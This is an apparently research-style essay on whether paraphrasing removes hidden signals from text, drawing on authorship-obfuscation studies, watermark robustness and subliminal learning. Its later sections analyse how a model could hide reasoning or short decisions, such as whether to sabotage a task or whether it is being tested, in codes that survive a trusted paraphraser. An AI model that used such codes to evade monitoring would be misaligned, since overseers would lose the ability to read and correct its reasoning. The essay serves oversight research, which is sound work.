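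The experiment had only 14 papers that were certainly Madison's. Kacmarcik and Gamon also changed the word counts directly, without writing any new sentences. A real edit that adds "upon" would change other counts too, perhaps by bringing in more of Madison's habits. Unmasking would probably have less advantage against a language model that rewrites every sentence, because the changes would not be limited to a few words.

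### How an obfuscator can respond

One way to try to counter a reader who expects rewriting is to choose changes at random. In *Effective writing style transfer via combinatorial paraphrasing*, Gröndahl and Asokan (2019) distinguish a weak adversary, who trusts the attributor's answer, from a strong one, who knows the author's tool and can train on its output. The strong adversary defeated three neural rewriting tools and their own program, ParChoice, usually with little loss of accuracy on untouched texts. ParChoice normally picks the paraphrase closest to a target style. When it picked paraphrases at random instead, the adversary's training on its output failed.

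The contractions show why randomness can help. Suppose one person uses the contracted form 90% of the time and another 10%. If a program tosses a coin to choose each form, both people's rewritten texts will use contractions about half the time, and no amount of training can recover the difference. But if the program leaves half of the contractions and full forms alone and tosses a coin for the rest, the rates will be 70% and 30%. An attributor would then be right 70% of the time with one contraction or full form to go on, and about 98% of the time with 25.

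Random choice fully hides an author's preference only if the new wording doesn't depend on the old. Language models also choose words partly at random, but a model that sees "don't" may be more likely to write "don't" than one that sees "do not". Some of the author's preference then survives, and pooling will reveal it. Random choice also doesn't hide features that the tool never changes. Gröndahl and Asokan themselves describe it as only a partial solution.

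Another response is to make changes that fool many attributors. Haroon, Zaffar and colleagues (2021) found in *Avengers Ensemble! Improving Transferability of Authorship Obfuscation* that Mutant-X does this poorly. When a support vector machine guided the search, the output fooled that machine 93.7% of the time but a random forest only 1.6% of the time. When a random forest guided it, the output fooled other random forests with the same features only 28.2% of the time. In *Two Birds with One Stone*, Rao, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness against a neural network that identified which of eight language models had written a text. Mutant-X lowered the network's accuracy by only about four points on average, compared with about 12 for translation through French.

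Haroon and colleagues therefore had ten classifiers guide Mutant-X by majority vote, each using 30 randomly chosen Writeprints features. Against eleven attributors, the rewritten texts evaded attribution 38.0% of the time, compared with 21.7% when a single random forest guided the search and 18.3% when a support vector machine did. Some meaning was probably lost, since the average METEOR score was 0.36, compared with 0.42 for the random forest and 0.40 for the support vector machine. The attributors still named the right author, out of five, for 62% of the texts.

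None of these attributors had trained on rewritten texts. Haroon and colleagues argue that choosing features at random also protects against adversarial training, because an adversary can't predict the choice, but they report no test of this. They also found that texts that fooled one group of classifiers fooled other groups, with different random features, 71.9% of the time, which makes the claim doubtful. If the groups have such similar weaknesses, an adversary could probably build their own group, use it to guide Mutant-X, and get training texts much like the author's.

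The author can also use a tool that the adversary can't obtain. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training is less effective against new methods, and the results for wrong guesses agree with this. But secrecy is hard to rely on, because an adversary may need only texts that have been through the tool, and many people now use the same few assistants for everyday writing. An employer might have hundreds of emails, with names attached, that staff polished with one of these assistants, and could train an attributor on them without knowing anyone's prompt.

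### Rewriting by language models

Mutant-X and the simplification program mostly replace words or apply simple rules. A language model rewrites the whole text, so the results of Zhai and colleagues may not apply to it.

There is good evidence about one kind of author, language models. The networks that Sun and colleagues trained on paraphrased chatbot responses had a retention of 92%. Fixed attributors can do far worse. In *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, four commercial models summarised the same documents, and classifiers trained on unmodified summaries named the right model 85.9% of the time. After an ordinary paraphraser called DIPPER rewrote the summaries, the same classifiers were right only 38.7% of the time. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, so retention was 22%. The two studies used different texts and paraphrasers, so adaptation may explain only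 part of the gap between 22% and 92%.

The researchers mainly wanted to make one model's summaries look like another's. With a language model's help, they wrote instructions for each pair of models. To make GPT's summaries look like Gemini's, for instance, a rewriter should split long sentences, use contractions and add words such as "this" and "also". A large model followed these instructions to produce several rewrites, a classifier chose the most convincing, and a small model called ForgePrint learned to produce similar rewrites in one step.

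ForgePrint never had access to the classifiers that tested it. Those classifiers attributed 60.8% of its rewrites to the intended model and only 14.3% to the true source. The rate for the true source is below chance, which gives a retention of −18%. As with the reversed contractions, such a low figure shows that the rewriting misled the classifiers, not that the source is unrecoverable. The researchers did not train any classifiers on ForgePrint's output, so the study doesn't establish how much of the original fingerprint is left.

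The researchers did test a smaller kind of preparation, adding the open model Gemma to the classifiers' list of possible authors. The success rate of a larger version of ForgePrint on news summaries fell from 61% to 19%, and the classifiers now attributed most of the rewrites to Gemma. When the researchers instead added Qwen, another open model, the classifiers attributed most of the rewrites to Qwen, so they were not simply recognising which model had done the rewriting. An unexpected attribution to an open model could alert an investigator to the rewriting, although it wouldn't reveal the source. The researchers then trained the larger ForgePrint further on examples that started from Gemma's own summaries, and its success rate rose to 69%. Each time, the side that adapted last had the advantage, a problem that also arises in AI oversight.

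The evidence is much weaker for individual people. Shokri and colleagues, Khan and colleagues and *The Assistant Erased You* all tested language-model rewriting against attributors trained only on original texts. Their results don't show how well the rewriting would protect authors from an adapted attributor, which might recover most of the lost accuracy, as it did with Mutant-X, or hardly any of it.

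The closest evidence is from Ma and colleagues' test, in which LUAR compared rewritten posts with other rewritten posts. LUAR had not been trained on such posts, but the same rewriter had processed both sets, so a change that affected every author equally would not have made the sets differ. This may be one reason LUAR still matched most accounts after KiP rewrote the posts. Clues in the subject matter may also have helped.

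Some of the loss is probably real, since *Voice Under Revision* found that language models make different people's texts more alike. But an attributor can still use small differences between authors if each author's own texts have also become more consistent.

A simple, direct test would have a language model rewrite many texts by people who write about the same subjects. An attributor would train on some of the rewritten texts and try to identify who wrote the others. As a baseline, a second attributor would train and be tested on the originals, cut to the same lengths. The experimenter should also vary the prompts and the rewriting model, to see what happens when the adversary guesses either one wrong, and pool several texts by each person.

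## Checking what the rewriting did to the meaning

A figure for how much authorship signal survives rewriting means little until we know how much of the content survived too. A rewriter could hide any author by deleting the whole text, and real rewriters fall somewhere between that and leaving the text unchanged.

PAN, the contest series that compared the early obfuscators, used three criteria. In *Overview of the Author Obfuscation Task at PAN 2018*, Potthast, Schremmer and colleagues call an obfuscator safe if nobody can attribute its output to the original author, sound if its output is a paraphrase of the original, and sensible if its output is well-formed and inconspicuous. An obfuscator that returned a blank page would be safe but neither sound nor sensible. Sensibleness matters for privacy as well as readability, because odd wording can reveal that somebody has disguised a text.

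PAN's *Author Masking* page calls the criteria orthogonal, since a program can meet any of them to any degree. Karadzhov and colleagues call them conflicting. The criteria are defined independently, but changes that hide an author tend to risk altering the text's meaning.

### Safety and meaning in the PAN contests

Seven programs had entered the contest by 2018. Potthast and colleagues tested them against 44 fixed verifiers and awarded points whenever a program overturned a correct "same author" decision. Overturning a decision earned more points if the verifier was generally accurate or if most verifiers had got that case right. The safest entry, the simplification program, earned about 43% of the possible points.

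Potthast and colleagues didn't consider any software good enough to check the other two criteria, so a person did it. In 2018 the assessor read three texts from each new program and graded their sensibleness from 1 (excellent) to 5 (fail), then compared them with the originals to judge soundness. The two new programs that year were a cautious one by Kocher and Savoy, with 20 rules such as replacing "in fact" with "actually", and a more aggressive one by Rahgouy and colleagues, which splits and joins sentences and replaces words. The other grades are from earlier contests, including those for a 2017 program by Bakhteev and Khazov.

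| Program | Sensibleness | Soundness | Among the three safest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplification | 2–3 | Incorrect | Yes |
| Averaging | 4 | Incorrect | Yes |
| Round-trip translation | 5 | Incorrect | Yes |
| Bakhteev and Khazov | 4 | Incorrect | No |
| Rahgouy and colleagues | 3 | Passable on average | No |
| Synonyms | 2 | Correct or passable | No |
| Kocher and Savoy | 1–2 | Passable | No |

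The three safest programs all failed on soundness. Bakhteev and Khazov's program also failed but was less safe, so damaging a text doesn't necessarily hide its author. The grades are rough because they are based on so few texts. Rahgouy and colleagues' program received one "correct", one "passable" and one "incorrect", and the "correct" text had hardly changed. Sources also disagree somewhat about the simplification program, as Zhai and colleagues cite an earlier PAN overview as giving it "passable" and even "correct" marks.

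Kocher and Savoy's program lost marks because it put sentences in a different order, though it left most of them unchanged. It often moved the whole second paragraph to just after the first sentence, and Potthast and colleagues suspected a bug. A test that compared the texts one sentence at a time would have missed this problem.

### What the damage looks like

Zhai and colleagues print sample output from the simplification program and Mutant-X. In a sentence about a woman who applied for a sales job, the simplification program changed "a few months later" to "a few years later". The result is grammatical and plausible, so a reader without the original would have no reason to doubt it. Elsewhere, the program changed a morning to an afternoon and a perfumed bear to a perfumed bobcat. Mutant-X's errors are easier to spot. In the sales sentence, it replaced "applied" with "utilize", which is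 a synonym for a different sense of "apply" and has the wrong ending.

Rewriting by rules can also damage meaning. Karadzhov and colleagues' averaging program turns phrases like "book of John" into "John's book", but the published rule applies to any two words joined by "of", so following it literally would turn "one of them" into "them's one". The program also replaces some rare words with their dictionary definitions and some common words with broader terms, which may be true but less informative, as when "bear" becomes "animal".

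Early round-trip translation was among the methods that changed meaning most. When Karadzhov and colleagues translated texts into Croatian and Estonian and back, the meaning often changed. Machine translation has since improved greatly, so these results are a poor guide to how well the method preserves meaning now.

### Word overlap

METEOR, which Banerjee and Lavie developed in 2005 to score machine translations, is the usual automatic measure of meaning in the older obfuscation studies. Let $m$ be the number of matching words (shared stems and synonyms count too), $P$ the share of the rewritten text's words that have a match, and $R$ the same share for the original. Let $c$ be the number of unbroken runs into which the matched words fall. In its original form, the score is

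$$\text{METEOR}=\frac{10PR}{R+9P}\left(1-0.5\left(\frac{c}{m}\right)^3\right)$$

The first factor mainly rewards keeping the original's words, and the second penalises changes of order.

The sales sentence shows that this approach can score a rewrite that changes the meaning above one that keeps it. The original is "When the sales slot came open a few months later, she applied." The simplification program changed "slot" to "position" and "months" to "years", so 10 of the 12 words match, in three runs. The score is 0.82, or 0.91 if METEOR's dictionary lists "slot" and "position" as synonyms. A faithful paraphrase, "She applied when the sales job opened up a few months later," also has 10 of 12 words matching, but in four runs, so it scores only 0.81.

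METEOR averages are therefore hard to interpret. Zhai and colleagues report an average of 0.46 for Mutant-X, with individual texts ranging from 0.3 to 0.7, and an average of 0.38 for the simplification program, with a range of 0.24 to 0.57. They consider these scores comparable to those in earlier work and say that the changes generally preserve most of the meaning. But a score of 0.38 shows only that the program changed a lot of words, which could happen in a thorough and accurate paraphrase or in a text full of errors.

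### Embeddings, entailment and later tasks

Embedding measures compare vectors instead of words. BERTScore, for example, uses a language model to give each word a vector that depends on its context, matches each vector with the most similar one in the other text, and averages the similarities. It can give a high score to a good paraphrase that shares few words with the original. However, words that appear in similar contexts, such as "months" and "years" or "morning" and "afternoon", tend to have similar vectors even when their meanings differ. A rewriter that chooses replacements by their embeddings, as Mutant-X does, also has a built-in advantage on these measures.

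Entailment tests come closer to measuring soundness. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second, and a trained classifier can estimate whether this holds. The test has to run in both directions, from the original to the rewritten text to check that the rewriter has added nothing false, and back again to check that nothing is missing. Replacing "bear" with "animal" usually passes the first test and fails the second, while changing "months" to "years" should fail both. These tests don't cover tone or emphasis, and they depend on the classifier's accuracy. Potthast and colleagues thought the classifiers of 2018 were too immature to replace a human assessor.

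A fourth option is to have a person or program perform a task using the rewritten texts and see whether performance suffers. This measures usefulness directly, but only for the chosen task. If the task is to decide whether a restaurant review is favourable, a rewriter could replace a favourable review with "I liked it" without hurting performance.

### When the measures disagree

Altakrori, Scialom and colleagues (2022), in *A Multifaceted Framework to Evaluate Evasion, Content Preservation, and Misattribution*, compared several measures on the same tools and added one based on question answering. A program generates questions from the original text and checks whether the rewritten text gives the same answers. The question "When did the sales job open?" would expose the change from months to years. An author can also see from the unanswered questions which information is missing and where,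 which a single score doesn't show.

The tools were Mutant-X, word replacement by the language model BERT, translation through other languages with a modern neural translator, and the minimal-change search from *Heuristic Authorship Obfuscation*. The table gives results for essays by ten people. I calculated retention from the accuracy of a fixed attributor, which was 77.6% on the original essays.

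| Rewriter | Retention | METEOR | BERTScore | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.678 |
| Mutant-X | 94% | 0.915 | 0.976 | 0.555 |
| Minimal changes | 90% | 0.867 | 0.966 | 0.582 |
| BERT replacement | 101% | 0.844 | 0.965 | 0.599 |
| Translation | 80% | 0.722 | 0.958 | 0.620 |

METEOR and BERTScore rank the four tools in the same order, and question answering reverses that order. Someone choosing a tool by METEOR would pick Mutant-X, which hid almost nothing here and came last on question answering. Translation came last on METEOR because it changes the most words, but it hid the authors best and, judging by question answering, lost the least information.

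Altakrori and colleagues trust the question-based measure more, because earlier research on summaries found that such measures agree better with human judges. They also read some of the translated sentences and found the content intact. But they had no human ratings. The scores also come from only about 42 sentences per tool, and even unchanged text scored just 0.678, so the smaller differences may be chance. METEOR scores vary widely between studies. Mutant-X averaged 0.915 in this study and 0.46 in Zhai and colleagues' tests, probably because it changed far fewer words here.

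The study also considers the risk that an obfuscator will make a text look like the work of one particular colleague, who may then get the blame. Altakrori and colleagues measure this risk by the entropy of the attributor's probabilities, divided by the maximum possible entropy. With three candidates, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give 73%, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 99%. A higher figure is better for innocent candidates because the probabilities don't strongly favor any one person. Translation produced the highest figure in all four tests, for instance raising it from 83.3% to 88.8% on the ten-author essays. Mutant-X lowered it slightly in two of the four, perhaps because its search stops as soon as a classifier attributes the text to somebody else.

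These figures partly depend on how the attributor assigns confidence. On essays by five people, it was right 96.4% of the time before any rewriting, yet its entropy was already 73.9% of the maximum. If its confidence had matched its accuracy, its entropy would have been below 13% of the maximum. An average also doesn't show how often the attributor confidently named the wrong person.

### Differentially private rewriting

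All the safety results so far depend on which attributor the researchers tried. Differential privacy instead offers a guarantee against every possible reader, including one trained on rewritten texts. The rewriter chooses its output partly at random, and a parameter $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) limits how much the output can depend on the input. If $M(x)$ is the rewriter's output for text $x$, then for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$ and any output $y$,

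$$P[M(x)=y]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(x')=y]$$

Reading the output can therefore change the odds between two possible originals by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. The same limit applies to the odds between two authors, since each author's rewritten texts are a mixture of outputs from the texts that person might write. If $K$ possibilities are equally likely beforehand, even a perfect reader will pick the right one no more often than

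$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+K-1}$$

This formula applies whether the possibilities are authors or messages, which is why strong settings damage the text:

| $\varepsilon$ for the whole text | 2 possible messages | 10 possible authors | 10,000 possible messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 10.9% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.2% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94.3% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.96% | 68.8% |

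With $\varepsilon$ at 1, an attributor can't do much better than chance among ten authors, but the intended recipient may misread a yes-or-no answer more than a quarter of the time. With $\varepsilon$ at 5, the guarantee is almost worthless to the author because it allows an attributor to be right up to 94.3% of the time, and the recipient still can't reliably tell which of 10,000 messages was sent. These are upper limits, so a real attributor might do far worse. A recipient may also be satisfied with a message that is nearly right.

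The guarantee weakens as an author's texts accumulate. Ten messages with an $\varepsilon$ of 1 each have a combined $\varepsilon$ of 10. If the guarantee covers one word at a time, the values also add up within a text, so an $\varepsilon$ of 1 per word becomes 100 for a message of 100 words. A small published $\varepsilon$ may therefore guarantee very little protection for the author of a whole document.

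Shokri and colleagues explain that some methods add random noise to the vectors that represent words or sentences. More noise gives a smaller $\varepsilon$ but makes the replacement words less related to the originals. Another method, DP-Prompt, adds randomness while a language model writes a paraphrase. Choosing words more randomly strengthens the privacy guarantee, but eventually the text stops making sense.

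*RL-Finetuned LLMs for Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Rewriting* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares four rewriting methods. DP-MLM, which is differentially private, replaces words using randomised predictions from a language model. StyleRemix, the paraphraser DIPPER and the paper's own program offer no differential privacy guarantee. The table gives results for Yelp reviews by ten authors. Lower scores are better for author identification, and guessing would score about 0.1.

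| Rewriter | Author F1 | BERTScore | Sentiment F1 | Overlap in names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleRemix | 0.684 | 0.930 | 0.779 | 0.804 |
| DIPPER | 0.674 | 0.920 | 0.723 | 0.317 |
| DP-MLM | 0.664 | 0.832 | 0.723 | 0.206 |
| Shi and colleagues' program | 0.505 | 0.916 | 0.764 | 0.081 |

DP-MLM hid the authors only slightly better than DIPPER and had a much lower BERTScore. A smaller $\varepsilon$ would have hidden them better but damaged the text more. The sentiment test, which classifies reviews as positive or negative, detected none of the extra damage.

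Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small Llama model to rewrite text. They rewarded it for a high BERTScore, a similar length and a less distinctive style, and penalised it for keeping the names of people, places, organisations and products. It hid authors best, although an F1 score of 0.505 still leaves a lot of signal. Its BERTScore was close to DIPPER's even though it had removed nearly all the names, which a reader would need to know, for example, which restaurant to avoid.

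### The limit for a faithful rewriter

Suppose a rewriter did preserve the meaning completely. Anything a reader could infer from the meaning of the original, they could then infer from the rewritten text too. In the notation of mutual information, let $m(T)$ be the meaning of the original text $T$, and $T'$ the rewritten text. A fully faithful rewriter has $m(T')=m(T)$, so

$$I(A;T')\;\ge\;I(A;m(T'))\;=\;I(A;m(T))$$

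For example, suppose an anonymous memo at a company with 1,000 employees describes a meeting from the point of view of someone who attended, and only three people did. If all employees were equally likely to be the author at first, identifying the author takes about 10 bits, and this fact alone provides 8.4 of them. Rewording can't remove those bits while the memo still describes the meeting. Peer reviewers who cite their own papers have a similar problem.

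Paraphrasing can still be useful under this argument. A rewriter whose output depended only on the meaning of the original would leave exactly $I(A;m(T))$ and remove the rest of the signal. Real rewriters leave more because their output still depends partly on the original wording.

The limit also depends on what counts as meaning. In an example from Altakrori and colleagues, round-trip translation through German and French turns "How is it going bro" into "How are you my brother?" The translation kept the question but lost the casual tone, which was a clue to who wrote it, so it preserved the meaning only if tone isn't part of meaning. Under a broader definition of meaning, the same rewrite counts as less faithful, and a faithful rewrite has to keep more of the signal.

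### Keeping only what the task needs

A rewriter may not need to preserve all the meaning. If the recipient only needs to know whether a review is favourable, a yes or no is enough, and it reveals at most one bit about the author. Shi and colleagues' program leaves out some of the meaning by removing names, and AAST does so by condensing each post first. In Sun and colleagues' experiment with chatbots, summaries removed about half of the signal and paraphrases removed very little, which suggests that leaving things out can work.

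To do this well, the rewriter needs to know how the recipient will use the text. In the memo example, a safety inspector may only need to know that somebody falsified a test, so the rewriter could leave out the meeting. But if the inspector later has to prove that a manager knew about the falsification, the meeting may be the main evidence. Details that make an accusation easy to check often also narrow down who could have made it.

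The rewriter must also identify which details matter for that purpose. This is easy for a star rating and much harder for an argument, where a minor remark in one paragraph may support a conclusion several paragraphs later. For a reasoning trace, the rewriter would have to identify which steps the model still needs to reach the answer, which may require much of the ability needed to solve the problem. Even then, a detail needed for the task can also carry the signal, and the rewriter can't remove that signal without removing the detail.

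## How far results about style apply to deliberate codes

An author's style is involuntary and spread over many features, so a rewriter that changes some of them usually leaves others. A deliberate code could be anywhere in a text, including in a detail that a faithful paraphraser has to keep. Such differences can make a code either easier or harder to remove than the authorship results suggest.

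### Fragile and redundant codes

The simplest codes are more fragile than style. Suppose a model begins an answer with "Sure" to mean yes and "Certainly" to mean no. A paraphraser that writes its own opening removes the whole hidden message, even if it copies the rest of the answer.

But a code can also repeat its message. Suppose 15 word choices in a text all encode the same yes or no, and each has a 70% chance of still being correct after paraphrasing. A decoder that follows the majority will be right about 95% of the time. The text has to be longer, though, because each bit now takes 15 word choices.

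Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, built a watermark with this kind of redundancy. With two of their three models, they could reliably detect it in 35 tokens even after random edits to 40–50% of them. The third model, Alpaca-7B, gave more predictable answers, which left less room for the watermark. They detected it in only about a quarter of those answers, and it was also less robust to some automated paraphrasing, which damages text differently from random edits.

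A code can also be in the content. Roger and Greenblatt give the example of a model that has to illustrate an abstract idea and hides information in its choice of illustration. The paraphraser may not find another illustration that fits. In authorship research, topic and ideas survive rewriting best, although nobody chose them to identify the author. Anyone designing a code to survive paraphrasing could start with those features, so average results for style overstate how well paraphrasing removes codes of this kind.

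### How many bits hidden reasoning needs

Identifying one of 15 equally likely authors takes 3.9 bits of information. An attributor can gather those bits from a whole document, and a second document by the same person adds evidence about the same question. A deliberate code might instead carry the intermediate results of a calculation. These differ from step to step, so evidence about one may not help a decoder read the next.

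Roger and Greenblatt's election-year code used 18 opening sentences, so it could carry 4.2 bits, about as much as identifying one author among 15. Most calculations would need more. A number from 0 to 9,999 takes 13.3 bits, so ten such numbers take 133 bits, as much as 34 of those attributions. A paraphraser that left 4 bits in each document would fail completely by the standards of authorship obfuscation, but encoding the ten numbers would still take more than 30 documents. At the limit of about 3 bits per kilobyte that Roger and Greenblatt report for their best paraphrasing, it would take 44 kilobytes of text.

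This is less reassuring if the model can do most of its reasoning openly and hide only the part an overseer would object to. A decision about whether to sabotage a task takes one bit to encode, and so does a note that the current task looks like a test. A paraphraser that prevents long hidden calculations may still let conclusions this short through.

### A model reading its own trace

An attributor has to learn each candidate's habits from samples. A model reading its own trace has the same weights that wrote the trace, so an association that led it to choose a word might also affect how it later interprets that word. The model would then share a code with itself without prior agreement. It also has the original question, which may help it work out what a damaged message meant. Both advantages would help a code survive in a form an outside reader couldn't use.

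The size of these advantages is unclear. Roger and Greenblatt point out that their hand-built codes rely on an agreed scheme and sometimes on long computations, so a model might not be able to arrange or carry out anything as good. But they also think a model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning might find irregularities in language that human designers would miss.

### A paraphraser weaker than the model

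Many authorship studies test a large language model's rewriting against a small classifier. In oversight, the imbalance may be reversed, because the trusted paraphraser may have to be the weaker model.

Roger and Greenblatt describe two ways in which a weak paraphraser could fail. It may detect a suspicious choice but be unable to replace it. Their extreme example is a large prime number in a cryptographic program, which could contain a hidden message. The paraphraser may also not understand the text well enough to change it safely. The order of two function calls, for example, could be a code or could be necessary for the program to work. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising models for text that is hard to paraphrase, such as a program that uses a prime that isn't from a common library.

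A code has some advantage even over a paraphraser as capable as the decoder. Suppose an answer contains $n$ hidden bits, perhaps as an invented acronym that a paraphraser will keep unless it recognises it as a code. If the paraphraser and the decoder each spot the message with probability $q$, independently of each other, then the average number of bits that get through is about

$$n\,q\,(1-q)$$

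because the decoder has to spot the message and the paraphraser has to miss it. With 30 bits and $q=0.9$, about 2.7 bits get through. If a weaker paraphraser spots the message only half the time, the average rises to 13.5 bits. Less would get through if the paraphraser and decoder tended to miss the same messages.

### Who adapts last

In stylometry, the attributor usually adapts last, because an author can't change a published text after the attributor has trained on output from the tool that rewrote it. In Zhai and colleagues' test of Mutant-X, such training raised retention from 54% to 99%.

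An adapted attributor moves after the obfuscator, but in oversight the paraphraser can move second. Roger and Greenblatt used this order in their experiments because developers could train the paraphraser after fixing the weights of the model it will check. If developers discovered a code that survived paraphrasing, they could train the paraphraser to remove it, and the model could not learn a new one through further training. Results for adapted attributors would then underestimate how well paraphrasing works. Roger and Greenblatt left training paraphrasers to future work, so their study doesn't show how much it would help.

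The paraphraser loses this advantage if developers train the model with paraphrasing already in place. If the model is rewarded for correct answers and a hidden code helps it find them, training will favour versions of the code that survive the paraphraser. The model would be in a stronger position than any adapted attributor, which can change only how it reads, because training can also change how the model writes.

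Developers could replace the paraphraser once training is over, since a code that survives one paraphraser may not survive another. The authorship results suggest this would help only partly, because attributors trained on one obfuscator's output still identified many authors when tested on the output of a different but fairly similar one.

### Watermarks after paraphrasing

A watermark is a deliberate code with a very short message, usually just that a particular model wrote the text. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, tested one that works as follows:

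1. Before the model picks each token, a secret rule uses the preceding token to select a random quarter of the vocabulary, called the green list.
2. The program adds a fixed amount to the model's scores for green tokens, so the model picks them more often.
3. A detector that knows the rule recreates the lists and counts the green tokens in the text.

If the text has $T$ tokens, $|s|$ of them green, and the green list contains a fraction $\gamma$ of the vocabulary, the detection score is

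$$z=\frac{|s|-\gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}$$

The detector's score is how many standard deviations the green-token count is above the number expected in unmarked text. A 200-token text should contain about 50 green tokens by chance, so if it contains 100, the score is 8.2. A threshold of about 4.3 limits false alarms to one in 100,000 unmarked texts, so a score of 8.2 is very strong evidence that the text is marked.

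Now suppose paraphrasing reduces the count to 65. The score falls to 2.4, and the detector misses the watermark. But paraphrasers tend to reuse some phrases, and any pair of neighbouring tokens that they leave intact keeps its colour. In an 800-token text with the same share of green tokens, 32.5%, the score is 4.9 and the detector finds the watermark again. In general, if green tokens are more common than chance by a fraction $\varepsilon$, the length needed to reach a score of $z$ is

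$$T=\frac{z^2(1-\gamma)}{\varepsilon^2\gamma}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is 0.3, so about 600 tokens are enough. If a paraphraser halved $\varepsilon$, the detector would need four times as much text. The extra text would compensate for the weaker signal, just as pooling several texts by one author does.

In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' experiments, the watermark detector's AUC was above 0.999 before paraphrasing. After GPT-3.5 or DIPPER rewrote the texts, it was still above 0.85 with 200 tokens and above 0.9 with 600. GPT-3.5 also shortened the 600-token texts to about 300 tokens, so part of the loss came from having less text. Fourteen graduate students, offered prizes for the best paraphrases, removed more of the watermark than either program. The detector still needed only about 800 tokens on average to identify their versions, at a false alarm rate of one in 100,000.

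More recent results look much worse for watermarks. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) summarises WaterPark, a 2025 comparison of ten methods in which one paraphrase by ChatGPT brought every method's detection rate below 30%. For SynthID-Text, Google's watermark, moderate paraphrasing lowered the rate from 99.8% to 49.8%. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), a detector for a newer watermark detected 34.9% of one model's texts and 57.0% of another's after Qwen2.5-7B had paraphrased them. It wrongly flagged at most 1.1% of paraphrased unmarked texts. The paraphrases were much closer in meaning to the originals than a second answer to the same prompt was.

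These results conflict less with those from 2023 than they appear to. If the scores of marked and unmarked texts follow bell curves of the same width, an AUC of 0.9 corresponds to a detection rate of only about 30% at a 1% false-alarm rate. The studies also differ in text length and paraphraser quality.

Tamim and Khan's own result is more extreme, but it rests on few texts. They used a small Qwen model to paraphrase texts with three kinds of watermark. The detectors had recognised only 20 of the 90 original texts, so many of the watermarks were weak to begin with. Of the 200 paraphrases made from those 20 texts, 199 lost the watermark.

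Watermarks are now widely used. The EU's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content since August 2026, and Google began using SynthID-Text in Gemini in 2024. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of the same method, which doesn't change the model's scores but uses a secret key to make otherwise random choices between suitable words. Anthropic expects the watermark to survive light editing but not a rewrite that replaces every word. Its support page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, lists paraphrasing and translation among the reasons Claude's text may have no detectable mark. Most outside researchers can't yet measure how much paraphrasing it takes to remove the watermark, because only certain organisations can use the detector.

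Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models. Before any paraphrasing, and with a false alarm rate of 1%, their detector recognised 39% of 200-token prose passages and 56% to 59% of 400-token ones. It did barely better than chance on computer code, with AUCs of 0.55 and 0.57. More than a quarter of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark, because the model had so little choice about what to write next. A hidden code in a model's word choices would have the same problem in a terse or rigidly formatted reasoning trace.

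Watermarks and attacks on them can both still improve. Paraphrasers change some parts of a text more than others, so the detector in *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) looks for stretches where the watermark is still strong. *AliMark* (2026) marks whole sentences instead of tokens, and *SemField* (2026) puts the watermark in the text's meaning. But Nemecek and colleagues cite a theoretical result that an attacker who can produce rewrites and judge their quality can remove any watermark that doesn't lower quality. A trusted paraphraser much weaker than the model may not be able to do both.

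Even if a watermark survives paraphrasing, a long message may not. Some watermarks carry several bits by using the message to choose the green list. With the shares of green tokens in the example above, such a code could carry roughly 0.21 bits per token before paraphrasing and 0.02 after. A four-digit number would therefore need about 64 tokens before paraphrasing and 650 after. The detector can still find the watermark in the longer text because it only has to determine whether one is present.

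### Traits passed on through training data

A paraphraser can also add a signal. In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025), a model watermarks existing texts by paraphrasing them. This works well on books and Wikipedia articles but less well on computer code. Experiments on subliminal learning suggest that a paraphraser can also add a signal by accident.

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output seems unrelated to the trait. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it write number sequences. They then trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of these sequences. The copy named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Undesirable behaviour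 can also spread this way. A model trained on a misaligned model's solutions to maths problems gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 8% of the time, even though the researchers had removed wrong solutions and any that looked misaligned. The rate was below 1% for models trained on well-behaved models' solutions.

Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say it Like that*, tested whether a choice of wording could have this effect. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved a certain animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences about other subjects. Another model discarded unfaithful paraphrases, and a filter removed words related to the animal. When the animal was the dolphin, a copy of GPT-4.1 nano trained on the remaining paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than a copy trained on a neutral model's paraphrases. The increase was 11.1 points for eagles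 and only 2 to 4 points for wolves, elephants and owls, and the result for owls could be due to chance. The effects were about as large when the sentences insulted dolphins or eagles.

The model with the preference did the paraphrasing in this experiment, so the result doesn't show whether an independent paraphraser would remove such a signal. It does suggest that a paraphraser with an unwanted trait could pass that trait to a model later trained on its paraphrases. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used an unrelated model as the paraphraser in *Phantom Transfer* and found that paraphrasing usually weakened the transfer of a trait but did not prevent it.

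In subliminal learning, the student has to train on thousands of examples, while in encoded reasoning the model only has to read its own trace. When Cloud and colleagues put the numbers in the model's prompt instead of training on them, the preference never appeared. This is some evidence that a model doesn't automatically pick up signals that a copy of itself left in a text. But nobody had trained the model to read those signals, whereas reinforcement learning could reward a model for using its own code.

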